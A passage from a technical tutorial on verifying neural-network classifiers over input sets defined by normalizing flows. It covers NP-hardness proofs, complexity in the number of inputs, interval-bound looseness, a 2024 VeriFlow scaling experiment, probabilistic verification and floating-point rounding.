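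These scores are encouraging evidence that the latent norm works as a ranking, but they are averages over pairs of real products. A solver searches for the worst point in the ball, including points that correspond to no product, so the checks on corners, bridges and images that don't belong are still needed even when the AUC is high.

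## How the cost grows, and where exactness ends

In the worst case, the time to verify a network grows exponentially with the number of ReLUs, and a flow adds ReLUs to the query. It also adds one latent variable per pixel, which rules out methods that work well only with a few inputs. Published exact proofs with a flow therefore cover only small sets of inputs and small classifiers.

### Why invertibility doesn't help in the worst case

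Verifying a ReLU network is NP-complete, meaning a solution is quick to check but no known method finds one quickly in every case. Katz, Barrett and colleagues gave a proof in the 2017 paper that introduced Reluplex. Sälzer and Lange found flaws in both halves of the proof and repaired them in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (2022).

The first half has to show that solutions are quick to check. The 2017 proof checks the counterexample itself, but doesn't rule out that every counterexample needs an enormous number of digits. Sälzer and Lange instead check the on-off pattern of the ReLUs. For a fixed pattern, a linear program finds a counterexample or shows that there is none in polynomial time. Verification therefore also takes polynomial time if the number of ReLUs stays below a fixed limit. With no ReLUs, a single linear program is enough, as *Security Properties of Neural Networks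 as Decision Problems* (2026) notes. The problem is therefore hard because of the ReLUs in a flow's conditioners, not its affine maps.

The second half has to show that a fast verifier could solve other hard problems. Sälzer and Lange use 3SAT, which asks whether some choice of true and false satisfies every clause of a formula, where a clause looks like "X₁ or X₂ or not X₃". They turn a formula with n variables into a network with one hidden layer and inputs between 0 and 1:

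m(x) = Σᵢ |xᵢ − ½| − Σ_c ReLU(1 − s_c(x))

Each absolute value takes two ReLUs. For each clause c, s_c adds up xᵢ for every plain variable and 1 − xᵢ for every negated one. The first sum reaches its maximum, n/2, only if every input is 0 or 1. The second sum subtracts a penalty for each clause the inputs don't satisfy. With the single clause above, the input (1, 0, 1) gives the maximum, m = 1.5, while (0, 0, 1) violates the clause and gives 0.5. The output can therefore reach n/2 if and only if the formula has a solution.

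A short further step extends this to flows. Let the flow be a single additive coupling layer with m as its conditioner:

F(z₁, z₂) = (z₁, z₂ + m(z₁))

Here z₁ holds n coordinates and z₂ is a single number. Let the network under test simply return x₂, and let the latent set be the box in which every coordinate lies between −r and r. The first weights of m can rescale this box to the range from 0 to 1. The largest possible x₂ is then r plus the largest value of m, so a fast verifier for this flow would also solve 3SAT. The layer has determinant 1 and an inverse that takes one subtraction, but these only make it easy to compute F or F⁻¹ at a given point, and a proof concerns every point in the set. (An ℓ1 ball is just as hard if it contains the corners of the 0–1 box. The conditioner first clips its inputs to the range from 0 to 1, and multiplies its output by a number larger than r so that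 z₂ can't make up for an unsatisfied clause.)

Adding a flow doesn't move the problem into a harder class either, since an on-off pattern for both networks is still quick to check.

### Few inputs help, but a flow has many

The number of regions to check depends on the number of inputs as well as the number of ReLUs. With two inputs, 100 ReLUs correspond to 100 lines, which cut the plane into at most 5,051 regions. With four inputs, there are up to about 4.1 million regions, which a computer can check one by one. With 100 inputs, all 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) activation patterns can occur. Low dimension can therefore make verification easier for a generator with four latent variables, like the one for runway images, but a flow for images of just 10 × 10 pixels has 100 latent variables.

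The number of steps needed to check every region is roughly proportional to n^((ℓ−1)d), where n is the number of ReLUs per layer, ℓ − 1 the number of hidden layers and d the number of inputs. According to *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025), this simple method is essentially optimal in the worst case, and no algorithm can keep d out of the exponent, if the Exponential Time Hypothesis holds. That hypothesis is a widely held conjecture that 3SAT takes exponential time. The paper also shows that verification becomes hard as depth grows, even when the network has only one input.

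Froese and colleagues study low dimensions partly because many researchers believe that real data lie near a low-dimensional surface. An invertible flow can't make use of that lower dimension.

Hard cases of exact verification don't always disappear when the weights are slightly random, as they would be after training. *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) proves this under a standard assumption about randomised algorithms. Verification therefore differs from the simplex method, which is slow on some specially built problems but fast on average after a small random change to the numbers. The proof starts from formulas for which either some assignment satisfies every clause or every assignment violates at least a tenth of them. The gap between a safe and an unsafe network then grows in proportion to the number of clauses, so Gaussian noise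 with a standard deviation of about 0.0005 on every weight is very unlikely to close it. The theorem covers networks built to be hard before the noise is added, and Soltanalian doesn't claim that trained networks are usually hard.

### What makes a flow query slow in practice

The conditioners often contain most of the ReLUs. In the 2024 experiments by Abu Zaid and colleagues, the flow contributed 300 ReLUs if each conditioner had one hidden layer, while the shallowest classifier had ten. Most of the possible case splits then concern the flow, although the user only wants to know about the classifier.

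The number of latent variables limits which kinds of splitting are practical. A verifier can split the input set into smaller boxes by halving the range of each latent variable. Doing this once for every variable gives 16 boxes for the runway generator, but 2⁷⁸⁴, or about 10²³⁶, for a flow on full-size MNIST images. A verifier for flows therefore has to split mainly on ReLUs.

Dense affine maps slow down every step of the search. A full LU map for MNIST puts all 784 variables into each of its 784 equations. Four such maps have about 2.5 million coefficients, compared with 40,000 for 10 × 10 images. VeriFlow's 1 × 1 convolutions avoid this problem.

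The affine maps also loosen interval bounds, even where they cancel. Take the matrix from the earlier example of a VeriFlow block:

A = [[1, 1], [0, 1]], A⁻¹ = [[1, −1], [0, 1]]

Let u₁ and u₂ both lie between −1 and 1. Applying A gives w₁ = u₁ + u₂, between −2 and 2, and w₂ = u₂, between −1 and 1. Applying A⁻¹ then gives v₁ = w₁ − w₂, which equals u₁ and so lies between −1 and 1. Interval arithmetic gives bounds of −3 and 3, three times too wide, because it treats w₁ and w₂ as independent even though both contain u₂.

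The effect can be much larger in high dimensions. If A is a d-dimensional rotation or reflection whose entries all have the same absolute value, applying A and then A⁻¹ makes the intervals d times wider. Three such blocks in 784 dimensions would widen them by a factor of nearly 500 million.

A user can remove this part of the error by rewriting the block. If s is the shift that the coupling layer adds, then

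A⁻¹(Au + s) = u + A⁻¹s.

The input now passes straight to the output, and only the shift goes through A⁻¹. In the example, the coupling layer adds ReLU(w₁) to w₂, so the shift is s = (0, ReLU(w₁)). Interval arithmetic bounds v₁ between −5 and 3 on the original block, and between −3 and 1 on the rewritten block. The true range is −1 to 1.

Linear bound propagation cancels A and A⁻¹ without rewriting, because it keeps each value as a formula in u. It still has to approximate the ReLUs in the conditioner, and A⁻¹ spreads the error in one coordinate to every coordinate mixed with it. Each additional block adds more of these errors, and the resulting bounds become the input range for the network under test.

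### The 2024 scaling experiment

In the 2024 version of *VeriFlow*, Abu Zaid and colleagues measured how the running time grows. They used the flow for the digit 0 on 10 × 10 images, and ran Marabou and ERAN to check whether a classifier labels every image from a given latent set as 0. They chose a property that holds, because a search can stop early if it finds a counterexample, which makes its running time a poor measure of how long a proof takes. They ran the experiments on a machine with a laptop processor.

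The first test measured the running times of Marabou and ERAN as the classifier's depth increased from one layer to fifteen, using the median of three runs. Both times grew roughly in proportion to the depth. Marabou was up to 70 times slower than ERAN, but both finished within seconds.

The second test used the same one-layer classifier with increasingly large latent sets. Marabou was about 50 times slower than ERAN on the smallest set, and its running time rose much faster than the size of the set. It reached the 200-second limit on a set that took ERAN 20 milliseconds, making it at least 10,000 times slower there.

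The first result is consistent with the complexity theory because, on a small enough latent set, most ReLUs can't change state, so an extra layer adds equations but few case splits. The second test shows what happens when the set grows and more ReLUs become undecided. That test is more relevant to a user who wants to cover 90% of the distribution, but it covered only parts of the most likely 1%, because ERAN couldn't take the full ℓ1 ball.

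In the second test, ERAN proved the property by bound propagation alone, without splitting any ReLUs. So there was a short proof that Marabou didn't find, and the property didn't need a long search. Abu Zaid and colleagues suspect that Marabou also relies on bounds computed in advance, and that these stop being useful once the set is too large. On a harder property, ERAN would have failed differently, by quickly returning "unknown".

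### Making the query cheaper

The natural remedy is to combine bound propagation with splitting, as tools such as α,β-CROWN do. Such a tool could settle an easy query like this one without splitting. In the worst case it still has to make exponentially many splits, and if it runs out of time, the user gets no verdict. The user can then retry with a smaller ball, but this gives a weaker guarantee and requires a correction for having tried several radii.

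Smaller conditioners reduce the number of splits. Halving 300 ReLUs to 150 divides the number of possible patterns by 2¹⁵⁰. But a smaller flow usually fits the data less well, which makes properties harder to prove. Smaller images also save time, but then the classifier has to work on them too.

A base distribution with the ℓ∞ norm makes the query easier to pose, though the flow may fit less well. Its effect on bounds depends on what the conditioner computes. For two simple functions, the table compares the largest value over the ball with the standard deviation under the base distribution. It uses 784 dimensions, the 90% ball of the Laplace distribution, and an ℓ∞ distribution whose norm hardly varies.

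| Function | ℓ1 ball | ℓ∞ ball |
|---|---|---|
| A single coordinate | 580 standard deviations | 1.7 standard deviations |
| The sum of all coordinates | 21 standard deviations | 48 standard deviations |

The ℓ∞ norm prevents any single coordinate from taking an extreme value, so it gives much tighter bounds for conditioners that depend on a few coordinates. But for a neuron that sums hundreds of coordinates with similar weights, the ℓ1 ball gives bounds about twice as tight, provided the verifier uses the ball itself rather than its bounding box.

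A user who only wants counterexamples can give up exactness. Zeng and colleagues do this for optimisation problems that contain a neural network. They give the network its own copy of the decision variables and let the two copies differ, but penalise the difference. An integer solver updates one copy and gradient steps update the other until the two match. On a problem with a network of six layers and 128 ReLUs per layer, applied to 500 samples, this took 8.7 seconds, while the exact encoding took at least 900. The same idea could separate a flow from a classifier. But in a non-convex problem the method can stop at a local optimum, so failing to find a counterexample would not prove that none exists.

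### How probable a violation is

A counterexample shows that the property fails somewhere, but a user may accept failures that are rare enough. To find out how rare they are, we compute the probability that f(F(z)) violates the property when z follows the base distribution.

The small network from the earlier example is simple enough for an exact answer. With a two-dimensional Laplace base, the flow is x₁ = z₁, x₂ = z₂ + ReLU(z₁), and the property is that f(x) = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) never exceeds 5. The flow's ReLU has two states, and the violations form one region for each:

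- If z₁ ≥ 0, the property fails when z₂ < −5. This region has probability e⁻⁵/4.
- If z₁ < 0, the property fails when z₂ < z₁ − 5. This region has probability e⁻⁵/8.

The total is 3e⁻⁵/8, or about 0.25%. A proof over a level set gives a weaker bound. The property holds up to radius 5, and the probability of a larger norm is 6e⁻⁵, or about 4%. This bound is 16 times the true value because the property also holds at most points outside the ball.

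Both steps become infeasible in larger networks. The number of regions can grow exponentially with the number of ReLUs. Each region is a polytope, a shape with flat faces, and its exact volume is hard to compute in high dimensions. Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023) prove in *The #DNN-Verification Problem* that counting the inputs that violate a property is #P-complete. The class #P contains the counting versions of NP problems, where the task is to count the solutions instead of deciding whether there is one. Computer scientists generally regard counting as much harder than deciding.

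Current methods therefore compute a lower and an upper bound on the probability and narrow the gap between them. Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2024), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*, do this with boxes:

1. Start with one box that contains every input.
2. Use bound propagation to check whether the property holds everywhere in the box or fails everywhere in it.
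3. If neither is certain, cut the box in two.
4. Repeat with the undecided box that has the highest probability, until the bounds are close enough.

With three boxes in the example, linear bounds prove that the property holds where z₂ ≥ −5 and fails where z₁ ≥ 0 and z₂ < −5, but they leave the box where z₁ < 0 and z₂ < −5 undecided. The probability of a violation is therefore between 0.17% and 0.34%. Cutting the undecided box at z₁ = −1 and z₂ = −6 gives four smaller boxes, one entirely safe and one entirely unsafe, which narrows the range to between 0.21% and 0.30%.

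Boxes are convenient when the coordinates are independent, because the probability of a box is then the product of one probability per coordinate. For a Gaussian with correlated coordinates, Boetius and colleagues start with independent coordinates and put the linear map that correlates them in front of the network. A flow can replace this linear map with a nonlinear one. Their method solved a set of queries about aircraft collision avoidance in an average of 21 seconds, compared with 33 minutes for an earlier tool. All their benchmarks had between one and eight inputs.

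Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, choose the cuts more carefully. They run the network on random inputs, keep mainly the ones whose outputs are close to violating the property, and fit a regression tree to them. The tree's leaves become the new boxes, so the cuts tend to follow the boundary between safe and unsafe inputs. On nine of the aircraft networks, which have five inputs, this left a gap of 0.015 to 0.076 within six and a half minutes. A basic method that always halves the longest side didn't finish in two hours on any of them.

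Li and colleagues got weaker results on a rocket-landing controller with nine inputs. Across four queries, the gap ranged from 0.08 to 0.65. They stopped splitting a box once its probability fell below 0.001, so a gap of 0.65 means at least 650 boxes were still undecided. They acknowledge that their method suffers from the curse of dimensionality in the worst case.

A flow's latent space suits these methods well in some respects. If the latent distribution is Laplace, its coordinates are independent and the probability of a box has a simple formula. If the flow has learned the distribution of its latent norm, the coordinates are usually dependent and the formula no longer applies. An exception is when the norm follows a mixture of gamma distributions that all have shape d, because the latent distribution is then a mixture of Laplace distributions with different scales.

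The number of dimensions is a much bigger obstacle. For a box in 784 dimensions to contain just 1% of the probability, it must on average include about 99.4% of the distribution in every coordinate. With a Laplace base, the box would have to extend from about −5.1 to 5.1 in each coordinate. Its corners have a norm of about 4,000, five times the radius of the 90% ball, so the verifier would have to prove the property for points far less likely than any in the level set. Smaller boxes are easier to prove but contain so little probability that no practical number of them would add up to a useful bound.

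Wang and Tsiotras (2025), in *BaB-prob*, avoid boxes by splitting on ReLUs. They report better results than earlier methods on medium- to high-dimensional problems, including MNIST and CIFAR-10 classifiers. The method replaces each region of the network with linear inequalities on the input and computes the probability that all of them hold. This probability is comparatively easy to compute for a Gaussian input, because weighted sums of Gaussian variables are also Gaussian. For other distributions, Wang and Tsiotras suggest numerical integration or random sampling, but with sampling the bounds hold only with some level of confidence.

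A user interested only in this probability could therefore train the flow with a Gaussian base. The calculation doesn't use level sets, so it doesn't matter that the Gaussian's are balls, which linear constraints can't describe. The flow only needs to be piecewise affine, so it could use the LU layers with leaky ReLUs that VeriFlow leaves out. Its determinant doesn't have to be constant, because a set of images always has the same probability as the set of latent vectors that produce it.

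For images, plain sampling is usually the practical choice. If 3,000 random vectors z produce no violation, the probability of a violation is below 0.1% with 95% confidence, regardless of the number of dimensions. This bound is tighter than the 10% guaranteed by a proof over the most likely 90% of the distribution, but it is not certain. The same is true of tests on real images.

### Real numbers and floating-point numbers

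Even a completed proof may not apply exactly to the deployed network. Most exact methods treat every value as a real number, while networks run in floating-point arithmetic, which rounds each result to a fixed number of digits. A network whose exact output is 5 may compute 5.000001 instead.

This makes counterexamples hard to judge. The annual contest used to accept counterexamples that broke a constraint by a small tolerance. Ladner and colleagues explain that this effectively relaxed the property being checked, so one tool could prove the original property while another found a counterexample to the relaxed version, and both would be right. Since 2026, the input of a counterexample must satisfy the specification exactly. The organisers run the network on that input with a fixed version of the software. If the output misses the required violation by at most 0.0001, the tool still gets full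 points, but its answer doesn't count as evidence against a tool that reported a proof.

The rule matters for flow queries because solvers often return points on the edge of the level set. A solver may find a point whose norm is exactly r, but rounding its coordinates to 32-bit numbers can push it just outside the ball. Near 820, the 90% radius for MNIST with a Laplace base, neighbouring 32-bit numbers are about 0.00006 apart. If the ball is an input constraint, the rounded point is not a valid counterexample. If the joined graph computes the norm as an extra output, as some encodings require, the output tolerance applies to the excess. Two files that describe the same query can therefore lead to different verdicts on the same point.

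The user can avoid this by searching for counterexamples in a slightly smaller ball and proving the property on a slightly larger one. Changing the radius by 0.001 changes the ball's probability by only about six in a million.

Saving a counterexample as an ordinary image rounds it much more coarsely. With 256 grey levels, each pixel can move by up to 0.002, and F⁻¹ may magnify the change. The saved image may then lie outside the level set or no longer violate the property, so the user should recompute its latent norm and rerun the classifier.

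The flow only describes the set of inputs, so a rounding error there shifts the edge of the set slightly. But a rounding error in the network under test can make the proved property false. The user can protect against this with a safety margin. If rounding can change the output by at most 0.001, the user can prove that the output never exceeds 4.999 instead of 5. In the worked example, the output stays below 3.89 on the 90% set, which leaves ample room for this margin.

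The verifier can also make rounding errors. α,β-CROWN computes its bounds in 32-bit or 64-bit arithmetic, and MILP solvers accept small violations of their constraints. Rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up would keep the bounds valid but take extra time. Boetius and colleagues leave rounding errors out of their probability bounds, though they write that their method could be extended to cover them.

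Some companies round a network's weights to save memory. Proving the property for all weights within a small tolerance would cover every such version at once, but *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* shows that this is hard even for the simplest networks, however small the tolerance. The weights become unknowns that multiply other unknowns, and the problem is then as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. Verifying the rounded network directly is far easier.

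Rounding in the flow matters if a deployed system uses the flow to check whether each new image lies inside the proved set. An image whose computed norm is just below the proof's radius may have a true norm just above it. The system should therefore accept an image only if its computed norm is within a slightly smaller radius.
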